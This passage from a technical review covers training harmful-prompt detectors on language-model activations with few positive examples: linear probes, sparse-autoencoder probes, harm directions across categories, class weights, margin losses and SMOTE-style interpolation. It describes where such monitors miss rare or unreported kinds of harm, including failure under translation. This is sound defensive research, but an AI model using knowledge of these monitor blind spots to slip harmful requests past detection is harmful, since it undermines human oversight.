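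In the multiple sclerosis data, phagocytes and oligodendrocyte C, a group of cells that occurs in the disease, had only three training cells each. None of the six losses overcame this shortage. The scGPT classifier recognised 9 of the 116 test cells of these two types when trained with plain cross-entropy, and 7 when trained with LDAM. On oligodendrocyte C, the highest F1 from any of the six losses was 0.329 with scGPT and 0 with Geneformer. Two simpler classifiers that used the gene measurements directly also scored 0 on both types.

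In all three models, the classifiers assigned 91% to 97% of the misclassified phagocytes to the same two cell types, oligodendrocyte A and an unspecified glial type. The cause seems to be biological, since phagocytes swallow oligodendrocyte material, including RNA, and so resemble oligodendrocytes in the measurements. This is the class overlap described earlier, which no weighting of the loss removes.

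Dong and Zhong then froze each fine-tuned network and trained a new linear probe, a class-weighted logistic regression, on its representations. The probe's F1 was between 0.175 and 0.465 on oligodendrocyte C and between 0.248 and 0.462 on phagocytes. In all six combinations of network and cell type, the probe scored higher than the network's own classifier did under any loss. They infer that the representations still contain usable information about both types, and that the classifiers fail to use it partly because of the losses.

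The first inference is sound, but the second is doubtful because the probe was trained on cells from the test set. In five-fold cross-validation, a probe is trained on four fifths of the cells and predicts the rest, and this is repeated until every cell has been predicted. The test set contained 34 cells of oligodendrocyte C and 82 phagocytes, so each probe learned from about 27 and 66 examples, compared with three for the network's classifier. The extra examples could explain the whole difference. The classifier also had to generalise from one group of patients to another, whereas the probe's training and test cells came from the same group.

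scBERT is the closest comparison to a probe on a language model because its encoder stayed mostly frozen. Fine-tuning changed all the weights of scGPT and Geneformer, so minority collapse could have affected their representations. The new probe also outperformed scBERT's own classifier on both types. A pretrained representation can therefore separate a rare class at least partly, even when three examples are too few to locate the boundary.

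### The error of an average

A very simple probe shows why few positives cause so much trouble. It sets w to the average harmful vector minus the average harmless vector. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe this "mass-mean" probe as a relative of one of their own. Each average is an estimate. If a coordinate has variance σ² within a class, its average over n independent examples has variance σ²/n. Adding this up over all coordinates gives the expected squared distance between the estimated and the true class mean:

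expected squared error = trace(Σ) / n

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the class, and its trace is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. The errors of the two averages are independent, so for w they add up:

expected squared error of w = trace(Σ₊) / n₊ + trace(Σ₋) / n₋

where the plus sign stands for the harmful class and the minus sign for the harmless one. Suppose that the vectors have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, so that both traces are 4,096. Ten positives and ten negatives give an error of 409.6 + 409.6, or about 819. Raising the number of negatives to 1,750 reduces the second term to 2.3 and the total to about 412. Even an unlimited supply of negatives would leave 409.6. Starting from equal numbers, extra negatives can therefore remove at most half of the error, while ten more positives would halve what remains.

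To see what this does to detection, suppose that both classes are normally distributed and that their true means lie 4 units apart. A probe with the correct w would separate them almost perfectly. The estimated w consists of the true difference, with a squared length of 16, and an error with a squared length of 412, so it points mostly in a random direction. The distance between the classes along w, measured in standard deviations, shrinks from 4 to roughly

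4² / √(4² + 412) ≈ 0.77

The table gives the consequences for other numbers of examples.

| Positives | Negatives | Squared error of w | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 819 | 0.65 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,750 | 412 | 0.71 | 6% |
| 20 | 1,750 | 207 | 0.78 | 10% |
| 100 | 1,750 | 43 | 0.93 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1,750 | 6 | 0.99 | 85% |
| true means known | true means known | 0 | 0.998 | 95% |

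With ten positives, the probe catches 6% of harmful prompts, although the representation makes it possible to catch 95% at the same false positive rate. Changing the threshold cannot close this gap because the error is in w.

The classes are usually easier to separate in real activations than in this example. Real activations have correlated coordinates and much of their variance lies in a few directions, so the error is concentrated there too. Harmful and harmless prompts may also lie more than 4 units apart. When the variance is concentrated like this, negatives are also useful for showing the directions in which prompts vary for reasons unrelated to harm. Linear discriminant analysis uses this information by multiplying the difference between the means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions with a large variance. This works if harmful prompts vary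 in roughly the same directions as harmless ones.

The limit of one half therefore applies to the error in the difference between the means, not to the number of detection mistakes. Extra negatives can be well worth having, and Tyagi and Heimersheim found that they help on average when there are only one to ten positives.

### Describing a prompt with fewer numbers

Since the error grows with the number of coordinates, a shorter description of each prompt should make the average of ten positives more accurate. With 16 coordinates of variance 1, the squared error of the harmful average would be 1.6 instead of 409.6. Sparse autoencoders seem to offer such a description. These networks convert an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable concept. A probe could then use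 only the few latents that matter for its target.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 two-class data sets, on subjects such as spam, hate speech and grammar. They took the last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and encoded them with sparse autoencoders that had between 16,000 and a million latents. For each data set, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

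Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much sparse-autoencoder probes would help a developer who already has ordinary methods. They trained five ordinary kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, on the original activations. They selected the one with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. Then they repeated the selection with the sparse-autoencoder probes among the candidates and measured the benefit as any improvement in test AUROC.

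The scarcity experiments varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024. The imbalance experiments varied the share of positives from 5% to 95% in both the training and test sets. The sparse-autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. They were selected on up to 40 of the 113 data sets, but selecting them did not improve test results. An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B gave the same result.

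Earlier, in 2024, Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes on a single data set about bioweapons. Their probes combined information from all tokens of a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined tokens in this way on 60 data sets, the sparse-autoencoder probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of them. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used all tokens.

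The null result covers only part of the problem of rare harms. A 5% positive share is an imbalance ratio of 19, far below the 175 of the spam experiment, and AUROC is a poor guide to performance at a 1% false positive rate. At the smallest training sizes, several methods often had perfect validation scores. The researchers broke these ties in favour of the sparse-autoencoder probes, so the choice of method at those sizes had little to do with quality.

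A plausible reason for the failure is that the probe selects its 16 latents from many thousands using the same few positives, so some irrelevant latents will differ between the classes by chance. A relevant latent can also be too narrow. One detected English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the prompts were translated into French, a drop that a developer with only English positives would not have seen.

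### Many kinds of harm

The calculation with class means treats harmful prompts as a single cluster, but the label covers requests as different as employment scams, racial hatred and data theft, which may form many small clusters. The distances between these clusters increase the variance of the harmful class, and so the error in its estimated mean. Ten positive examples cover at most ten kinds of harm, so if there are 55 kinds, at least 45 have no example.

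In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harm, using ten prompts per kind and ten harmless prompts for comparison. The probes averaged about 90% accuracy on held-out data. As a harder test, the researchers combined the probes into one detector that flagged a prompt if any probe did, and applied it to 100 harmful prompts from another collection and 100 school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell to 65% on average, where chance is 50%. In the early and late layers, the detector missed many of the harmful prompts.

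They also tested whether each kind of harm occupies a single direction. For each kind, they removed the probe's direction from all activations and trained a new probe on the result. The new probes still reached about 87%, so information about each kind of harm is spread over more than one direction.

However, the weight vectors of Shah and colleagues' 55 probes are too similar to look like 55 separate clusters. A single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length in every layer but one. When the vectors were grouped automatically, the groups were unrelated to the data set's broader categories of harm. Part of the similarity between the vectors may be an artefact. The probes apparently shared the same ten harmless prompts, and any error in the average of those prompts would push all 55 directions the same way.

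Maruyama and Pace had 1,000 prompts for each of seven kinds of harm, so sampling error is a much smaller concern. They found that the directions for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drugs lay close together, while the direction for privacy violations remained clearly apart from them, even in the finished model. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. *HarmProfile* (2026) reports a similar pattern in harmful texts written by language models, although it uses a general text embedding and not the activations of a monitored model. In that embedding, hate speech, privacy violations and sexual content form tight clusters, whereas fraud and illicit activity are more spread out and partly overlap.

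The different kinds of harm seem to share a component, though each also has features of its own. The shared component would explain why one direction per layer works across many categories in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. It also means a probe trained on kinds of harm with many examples will probably catch some examples of a rare kind. How many it catches depends on how closely the rare kind resembles the others, and privacy violations would be harder to catch this way than financial crime.

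A developer's few positives are also unlikely to be a random sample of all harmful prompts, since they may come from a single incident or one group of attackers. If all ten concern cyberattacks, their average estimates where cyberattack prompts lie. A hundred more from the same source would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to prompts about nerve agents. The formula trace(Σ)/n does not measure this error, because it assumes independent examples from the whole class.

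## How far do class weights and decision thresholds go?

Before generating new positive examples, a developer can give more weight to the existing ones or move the decision threshold. Both take almost no effort, so synthetic examples are only worth making if they work better than either.

### What a weight does to a probability

Take all prompts with the same representation x, and let p be the share of them that is harmful. If the probe returns q for these prompts and each harmful example has weight a, their average loss is

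−a·p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the best possible q:

q / (1 − q) = a · p / (1 − p)

The weight multiplies the odds by a, and so adds log a to z, the log-odds in the logistic regression. If 2% of the training examples are positive, a common choice is a = 98/2 = 49, which gives both classes the same total weight. A prompt with a true probability of 2% has odds of 1 to 49, which the weight turns into even odds, or 50%. A prompt at 10% moves to 84%, and one at 0.1% to 4.7%. Every log-odds value rises by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Flagging everything above 50% with the weight selects the same prompts as flagging everything above 2% without it.

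The 2% threshold also follows from how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful prompt is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a prompt that has probability p of being harmful is worthwhile when 49·p exceeds 1 − p, which means when p is above 2%. An advantage of moving the threshold is that the probabilities stay calibrated.

The equivalence assumes a model that can return the correct probability for every x. A linear probe often can't, because the true log-odds may not be a linear function of the vector. The class weights then influence where the probe makes errors. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of a linear model fitted to data from a higher-order polynomial, where different weights usually produce a different model. In such cases, class weights can change the direction of w, which can improve or worsen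 the ranking.

Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) compared balancing with threshold tuning in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* They trained seven kinds of classifier on 73 tabular data sets, with and without copied or synthetic minority examples to balance the classes. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, balancing raised the F1 score of all seven. When they chose the threshold on held-out data instead, balancing helped only a small neural network and a support vector machine, whose threshold could not be tuned because it returned labels without probabilities. Much of the apparent benefit of balancing therefore came from comparing it with unbalanced training at a poorly chosen threshold.

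Balancing did raise AUROC, which doesn't depend on the decision threshold, for five of the seven classifiers. It did not help the two strongest, XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many decision trees. Logistic regression was not among the seven, so the experiment doesn't show whether balancing would help a logistic-regression probe.

Choosing a threshold for a monitor with a fixed false positive rate requires only harmless prompts, so a shortage of positive examples doesn't prevent it.

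### Losses with a built-in correction

Many training losses for imbalanced data modify the cross-entropy −log p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of an example's true class y. In the table, N is the number of training examples, K the number of classes, n_k the size of class k, π_k its share of the training set, and z_k the score that softmax turns into p_k. *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance* (Hosseininasab and Shugan, 2026) lists several of these formulas.

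| Loss | Formula for one example of class y | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | −a_y · log p_y, with a_k = N / (K·n_k) | Gives every class the same total weight |
| Class-balanced | −a_y · log p_y, with a_k proportional to (1 − β) / (1 − β^(n_k)) | Allows for examples of a large class that partly repeat one another |
| Focal | −(1 − p_y)^γ · log p_y, usually with a class weight | Reduces the influence of examples that are already easy |
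| Logit-adjusted | −log p_y, after adding τ·log π_k to every z_k | Keeps the class shares of the training set out of the learned scores |
| LDAM | −log p_y, after subtracting C / n_y^(1/4) from z_y | Keeps the boundary further from small classes |

The class-balanced loss has a constant β between 0 and 1. At 0, all classes have equal weight, and as β approaches 1, the weights approach those of weighted cross-entropy. With ten positives and 1,750 negatives, weighted cross-entropy gives a positive 175 times the weight of a negative. The class-balanced loss gives it about 161 times the weight at β = 0.9999 and 83 times at β = 0.999.

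Focal loss weights each example by its difficulty. With the usual γ = 2, an example with p_y = 0.5 keeps 25% of its loss, and one with p_y = 0.9 keeps 1%. Thousands of obviously harmless prompts then add very little to the total loss.

*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains how logit adjustment follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of class k given x is proportional to π_k times the probability of x within class k, so subtracting log π_k from each score gives the scores for a population in which all classes are equally common. A developer can do this after training or include the term in the loss, as in the table. In the loss, the term has the opposite sign because the network learns the corrected scores directly. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives both versions, for a collection with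 6,472 images of the most common species and five of the rarest.

With 2% positives and τ = 1, logit adjustment adds log 0.98 − log 0.02 = log 49 to the log-odds, the same shift as a weight of 49. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that the correction is unbiased only if the original model is calibrated on the training distribution. A pure shift like this would explain why logit adjustment gained recall but lost precision on the rare cell types in Dong and Zhong's comparison.

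LDAM, the label-distribution-aware margin loss, has a different justification. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, start from a bound on the test error of each class. Its main term is proportional to 1/(γ_k·√n_k), where the margin γ_k is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example of class k. With two classes, shifting the boundary without turning it adds to one margin what it takes from the other. Minimising

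1/(γ₊·√n₊) + 1/(γ₋·√n₋)

with γ₊ + γ₋ fixed gives margins proportional to 1/n^(1/4). With ten positives and 1,750 negatives, the boundary should lie 175^(1/4), or about 3.6, times as far from the nearest harmful example as from the nearest harmless one. Since w stays the same throughout this derivation, a developer could get the same boundary by moving the threshold.

### Learning the representation first

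In a network that learns its own representation, weighting the loss also changes the representation, sometimes for the worse. Cao and colleagues trained image networks with and without reweighting or resampling, then tested the quality of the representations by training linear classifiers on them with a large balanced data set. Early in training, before the learning rate dropped, both methods gave worse representations than ordinary training. Cao and colleagues therefore train without class weights at first and add them only in a later stage with a low learning rate.

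Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, separate the two stages completely. They train the whole network on the data as it is, then freeze the representation and correct only the last layer, in one of several ways:

- Classifier re-training fits a new last layer to batches with equal numbers from every class.
- τ-normalisation divides each classifier vector w_k by |w_k|^τ, which needs no further training. At τ = 0 nothing changes, and at τ = 1 all vectors have the same length.
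- Learnable weight scaling also keeps the direction of each w_k, but learns its length from class-balanced batches.
- A nearest-mean classifier discards the vectors and assigns each input to the class with the closest average representation.

If minority collapse has merged two classifier vectors, rescaling them can't separate the classes again, but re-training the classifier can, provided the representations are still distinct. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) found that balanced re-training improved accuracy on rare classes even when the first-stage loss already accounted for class sizes. It also cites earlier work showing that two-stage methods can change calibration while improving accuracy.

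A probe on a language model already has this two-stage form, since the language model's training is the first stage and the probe is the new last layer.

### Why the weights can stop mattering

A probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers can almost always separate 1,760 training examples perfectly. The logistic loss has no minimum on such data. Once the probe separates the examples, doubling w and b doubles every z and moves every probability closer to its label, so training can keep lowering the loss by making w longer. This doesn't change how the probe ranks examples, because the ranking depends only on the direction of w.

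Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent without a penalty brings w to the maximum-margin direction. This is the direction of the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and a hard-margin support vector machine finds the same one. With y = 1 for harmful and y = −1 for harmless examples, it is the solution of

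minimise |w|² subject to y·(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example

The weights don't appear in this problem. Copying the positives doesn't change it either, because a copy repeats a condition that is already there.

An example well on the correct side of the boundary, with m = y·z, contributes about e^(−m) to the loss, so as w grows, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the total. Giving an example a weight of a changes its contribution to a·e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − log a)). This has the same effect as reducing m by log a, which is about 5.2 for a = 175. This reduction is large when m is around 1, but negligible when m is in the hundreds.

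The simplest case has one nearest example on each side, at distances d₊ and d₋ from the boundary. The constant b stops moving when the two examples pull on it equally, so that a·e^(−|w|·d₊) = e^(−|w|·d₋). Taking logarithms gives

d₊ − d₋ = (log a) / |w|

With a = 175, the boundary is 1.03 units further from the harmful example than from the harmless one when |w| is 5, but only 0.10 units further when |w| is 50.

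*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the theorem to weighted losses. Its bound on the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. The weights affect only the bound's constant factor, so they can change how fast training converges but not the direction it converges to. If the classes overlap in the training data, the weights do affect the final solution, along the directions of overlap.

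Convergence at a rate of 1/log t is so slow that halving the distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A developer may therefore stop training long before the class weights lose their effect. The theorem also depends on the optimizer and the loss. Soudry and colleagues note that other optimizers, such as Adam, can lead to a different direction. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that the result fails for losses that fall off too slowly as m increases. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (2023) extends the result to large step sizes.

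Byrd and Lipton found the same effect in neural networks, which the theorem for linear classifiers doesn't cover. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected the share of test pictures that the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. The result was the same with the Adam optimizer.

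Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. It behaved the same way, but the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so they would still see an effect. In another test, Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images of cats or dogs and reduced the weight of the other class by the same factor to compensate. The networks still favoured the larger class.

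### Penalties, early stopping and margins

An L2 penalty, which penalizes the squared weights of the model, stops w from growing indefinitely, so the term (log a)/|w| no longer shrinks to zero. Early stopping has a similar effect because it ends training while w is still short. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of the class weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, presumably because it doesn't limit the length of w. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small student-style project on the same kind of images, reached the same result.

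The effect of a class weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, which developers normally choose for other reasons. Byrd and Lipton raise, but do not answer, the question of how to choose a penalty that produces a particular weighting effect. A developer can at least tune the weight and penalty for ranking and choose the threshold afterwards, instead of relying on their combination to place the boundary.

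A very strong penalty also makes the direction of w independent of the class weight. It keeps w near zero, so the probe gives every training example almost the same probability p₀. If the penalty doesn't apply to b, the best b satisfies

a·n₊·(1 − p₀) = n₋·p₀

The positives and negatives then have equal total pull on w, and w points along the difference between the average harmful vector and the average harmless vector. This is the mass-mean probe of the previous section, for any a. Without a penalty, w ends up in the maximum-margin direction, again for any a. Class weights can therefore change the final ranking on separable data only at intermediate penalties.

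Other losses aim to change the margins even when w grows without limit. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, cover most of them with one formula, the vector-scaling loss:

ω_y · log(1 + e^(ι_y) · e^(−Δ_y·m))

Here ω is a class weight, ι is an additive correction like the one in logit adjustment, and Δ multiplies the score. As w grows, Δ·m grows too, while ω and ι stay the same. Kini and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier on separable data, only Δ affects the limit. The harmful class ends up with Δ₋/Δ₊ times the margin of the harmless one.

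The simulated datasets had 100 examples each, a tenth of them from the minority class, and up to 300 features. Once there were enough features to separate the classes, logit adjustment did no better than an ordinary support vector machine. Training with the multiplicative loss gave a lower balanced error, which is the average of the two classes' error rates.

LDAM also uses an additive term, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because Cao and colleagues fix the lengths of the representations and classifier vectors at 1, so the vectors can't grow. Their claim that the loss does not converge to the ordinary maximum-margin solution is therefore consistent with the theorem.

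Multiplicative terms can do harm early in training. When all scores are still zero, Δ acts exactly like a class weight, so the smaller Δ₊ gives the minority less weight. Kini and colleagues add ι to offset this. *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024) describes a related problem under extreme imbalance, when many minority examples are on the wrong side of the boundary and a small Δ₊ reduces the loss on them.

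For a probe, even the multiplicative terms may only move the threshold. The classifier in the theorem has no constant b, so w has to change direction to produce unequal margins. If b is free, the conditions for a margin ratio of δ are w·x + b ≥ δ for harmful examples and w·x + b ≤ −1 for harmless ones. Subtracting (δ − 1)/2 from b makes the two margins equal again, so the best w has the same direction for every δ, and recall at a 1% false positive rate doesn't change.

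### When some harms go unrecorded

All these corrections treat the recorded positives as a random sample of the minority class. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) states this assumption for logit adjustment, which requires inputs within each class to have the same distribution in training and in use. Harmful examples collected from user reports probably violate this assumption, because users report some kinds of harm more often than others.

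Hosseininasab and Shugan call this localized minority imbalance. In their example, a data set of company bankruptcies, small firms often disappear from the records when they fail but stay in them when they survive, so bankruptcy looks rarer among small firms than it is.

Let r₊(x) be the chance that a harmful prompt with representation x enters the training set, and r₋(x) the same chance for a harmless prompt. Bayes' rule gives

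recorded log-odds = true log-odds + log( r₊(x) / r₋(x) )

A class weight or a new threshold can remove the last term if the ratio r₊(x)/r₋(x) is the same for every x, but not if the ratio varies with x, because each can only offset a constant.

Suppose the training set includes all harmless prompts, half of the harmful prompts about cyberattacks, and only 1% of the harmful prompts about scams. If a cyberattack prompt and a scam prompt each have a 20% true probability of harm, a model that fits the recorded data perfectly gives them 11% and 0.25%. Giving harmful examples a weight of 2 corrects the cyberattack prompt to 20% but raises the scam prompt only to 0.5%. A weight of 100 corrects the scam prompt but raises the cyberattack prompt to 93%. The model also ranks prompts incorrectly, scoring a cyberattack prompt with a true probability of only 1% above the scam prompt.

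The recorded data can't reveal the distortion. Adding any function of x to the true log-odds and subtracting it from the last term leaves the recorded log-odds unchanged, so a kind of harm that rarely occurs looks the same in the data as one that people rarely report.

Hosseininasab and Shugan deleted 95% of the minority training examples from eight tabular data sets, preferentially those with low values of a randomly chosen feature, and left the test sets intact. Class weights, focal loss, logit adjustment and several oversampling methods all performed poorly in the regions with the most deletions.

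Their own method uses a decision tree to divide the data into regions where the distortion should be roughly constant. It then trains one classifier per region, using that region's majority examples and all minority examples, and averages the results. This gave the best overall scores under localized imbalance, but existing methods did better when the deletions were random. The data sets had between 8 and 19 features, so it's unclear whether a tree could find useful regions in a 4,096-dimensional space.

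An ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed the problem. In the regions with few deletions, classifiers trained on the damaged data without correction outscored those trained on the original data. Hosseininasab and Shugan recommend collecting labels from the regions where positives may be missing. For a harm detector, labelling a random sample of traffic would be a slow way to do this, since at a base rate of 0.01%, only about one in 10,000 prompts is harmful.

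## How does interpolation make new minority points in latent space?

Copying a positive has the same effect as giving it a larger weight, so it adds nothing to class weighting. Interpolation creates new points between existing positives. Its standard form is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) proposed it in *SMOTE* because a decision tree trained on copies draws small, specific regions around the repeated examples, which makes the tree larger but no better at recognising new positives. Points between the examples should make it draw broader regions. On mammography records with 260 positives and 10,923 negatives, heavy copying produced much larger trees than SMOTE, and those trees recognised fewer positives.

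The idea for SMOTE came from handwriting recognition, where researchers had rotated and skewed real characters to get more training images. SMOTE requires only vectors, while rotating and skewing require some knowledge of the data, since a rotated 6 can become a 9.

### The rule and its six choices

SMOTE creates a synthetic example in four steps:

1. Take a minority example x_i, the seed, and find its five nearest neighbours among the other minority examples.
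2. Pick one of these neighbours at random as the partner, x_j.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1.
4. Add the following point to the training set, labelled as minority:

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i)

Intharah and colleagues break the rule down into six choices and describe its many variants by the choices they change.

| Choice | In SMOTE | A variant that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples are seeds | All of them, equally | Borderline-SMOTE uses only those with majority examples among their nearest neighbours |
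| How many points each seed produces | The same number | ADASYN creates more points where majority examples are close |
| Which partner to use | One of the five nearest minority neighbours | KMeans-SMOTE picks partners within a cluster |
| Where the new point lands | Anywhere on the line segment, with equal probability | A modified SMOTE can place it beyond the partner |
| What to remove afterwards | Nothing | SMOTE-ENN deletes ambiguous points |
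| When to run | Once, before training | Deep Over-sampling repeats the process during training |

For a linear probe, where the new point is placed matters most, but only 13 of the 37 methods examined change this, while 24 change the choice of seeds.

Suppose that a latent space has only two dimensions and that a probe computes z = x₁ + 2x₂ − 4. Two harmful prompts have the vectors (1, 3) and (3, 1). Their scores are 3 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 95% and 73%. With λ = 0.25, SMOTE moves a quarter of the way from the first to the second:

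x_new = (1, 3) + 0.25 × (2, −2) = (1.5, 2.5)

The new point has a score of 1.5 + 5 − 4 = 2.5, which is also a quarter of the way from 3 to 1.

The pseudo-code in the original paper instead draws a new random number for every coordinate, so the new point can land anywhere in the rectangle with the two examples at opposite corners. Drawing 0.1 for the first coordinate and 0.9 for the second gives (1.2, 1.2), whose score of −0.4 is lower than that of either example. The text of the paper describes a point on the segment between the two examples, which is the version Intharah and colleagues use as the standard rule.

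With ten positives and 1,750 negatives, SMOTE needs 1,740 synthetic points to balance the classes, or 174 from each positive. Ten positives form only 45 pairs, so all 1,740 synthetic points lie on at most 45 line segments in a 4,096-dimensional space. Restricting each positive to its five nearest neighbours also does little to keep the pairs close together, because it excludes only four of the nine other positives.

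### Why interpolation moved from inputs to latent vectors

Interpolation assumes that a point between two members of a class also belongs to that class. This is plausible for tabular data such as ages and blood pressures, but the average of two photographs looks like a double exposure, and text prompts can't be averaged.

In *Deep Over-sampling Framework for Classifying Imbalanced Data*, Ando and Huang (2017) applied SMOTE to raw images and found it did not improve their classifiers. They argued for interpolating between the representations inside a network instead, because deep networks tend to learn spaces in which each class is locally close to linear. A mixture of two neighbours is then more likely to stay within the class.

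*Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2022) applied three versions of SMOTE separately to the pixels and to the representations just before the last layer, using four imbalanced image data sets. Using the representations gave higher balanced accuracy (the average of the classes' recalls) in 10 of the 12 comparisons. With standard SMOTE, the difference was large for hair colour in photographs of celebrities (79.7% against 73.9%) but only one percentage point on CIFAR-10.

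These results don't isolate the effect of interpolating in latent space instead of pixel space, because the training also differed. When the researchers interpolated pixels, they trained the whole network on the rebalanced data, which Cao and colleagues found can damage the representations. When they interpolated representations, they first trained the network on the original data and then retrained only its last layer. Some of the advantage may therefore come from training in two stages.

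A probe takes latent vectors as input, so its developer can interpolate directly in latent space. The new vector does not have to correspond to any prompt a person could write.

### Deep Over-sampling

Ando and Huang designed their method for a network that is still learning its representation. It proceeds as follows:

1. Train an image network on the imbalanced data in the usual way.
2. Compute the representation of every training image. Group each minority image with its k nearest neighbours from the same class, where k is usually between 3 and 10.
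3. Draw random positive weights that add up to 1, and use them to form a weighted average of the vectors in the group. Repeat this to get several averages for each image.
4. Continue training with two losses. One is a classification loss on the vectors in the group. The other is the weighted sum of squared distances from the image's representation to those vectors, which is smallest when the representation lies exactly at the weighted average.
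5. Recompute the representations and repeat from step 2.

In this method, the network learns to map a real image to the synthetic point. Synthetic points are averages, which lie closer to the centre of a class than most of its members do, so each round moves the class's representations closer together.

The first test used rotated handwritten digits on random backgrounds, with images deleted unevenly across the classes. With 40% of the data deleted, Deep Over-sampling had an average recall of 75.4%. Two earlier methods had reached 70.1% and 56.5% in their own published tests. With no deletions, all three were within two percentage points of one another.

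A second test removed up to 99% of the images of four randomly chosen digits. The printed precision and recall seem to be swapped, because as printed, the figures for three rare digits together would require almost three times as many predictions as there were test images. The F1 score is the same either way. On photographs of house numbers, with 99% of the rare digits' images removed, F1 for the rare digits rose from 0.42 with the ordinary network to 0.64 with k = 5, and AUPRC rose from 0.74 to 0.80. With k = 10, F1 was 0.55, and AUPRC was 0.73, no better than the ordinary network's. Ando and Huang consider the method generally insensitive to k, but the results on this data set don't support that.

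Deep Over-sampling also raised F1 by two to four percentage points on three balanced data sets. Some of its benefit therefore comes from pulling examples of the same class closer together, which a developer cannot do when the representation is frozen.

### DeepSMOTE

DeepSMOTE (Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla, 2022) turns the interpolated vectors back into inputs. It trains an encoder to compress each input into a short latent vector and a decoder to reconstruct the input from that vector. According to *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* (2025), which applied the method to security data, training also permutes the encoded samples before decoding them, so that the decoder learns to produce varied samples. To generate new examples, DeepSMOTE encodes the minority class, applies SMOTE to the latent vectors and decodes the results. A separate classifier then trains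 on the decoded examples as if they were real.

The survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (Yousefimehr, Ghatee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that interpolate between examples from methods that learn the distribution of the minority class. DeepSMOTE has elements of both. It chooses new points by interpolation, then uses a decoder learned from data to turn each point into an example.

Cheng, Mai and Lin (2023) tested DeepSMOTE independently on CIFAR-10, with imbalance ratios of 10, 50 and 100. At each ratio, the class sizes either declined gradually or fell into two groups, large and small. Cheng and colleagues compared DeepSMOTE with ordinary training that adds class weights only in a late stage, as Cao and colleagues proposed. DeepSMOTE was more accurate in four of the six settings, by at most 1.6 percentage points, and less accurate in the other two, by up to 0.7 points. It also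 required training two additional networks.

The similarly named *Deep Synthetic Minority Over-Sampling Technique* (Mansourifar and Shi, 2020) has no encoder and interpolates the original features. It joins two minority examples into one vector of double length and trains a network to output a point that SMOTE would place between them. If the network minimises squared error, its best output is always the midpoint, because SMOTE chooses the position on the segment at random and the network cannot predict it from the pair. With a decision tree on ten tabular data sets, the method beat SMOTE in precision, F1 and AUROC on five data sets and lost on all three measures on one.

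### Interpolation towards the majority

SMOTE never places a coordinate of a new point outside the range between its two parents. *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* treats this as its main weakness. The paper judges the quality of a representation by how far the test examples of a class lie outside the range of its training examples. For each class, it computes

gap = sum over coordinates of [ max(0, max_test − max_train) + max(0, min_train − min_test) ]

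and then averages the gaps of all classes. The gap grew as classes became smaller, and SMOTE left it unchanged. It was also two to almost four times as large for false positives as for true positives.

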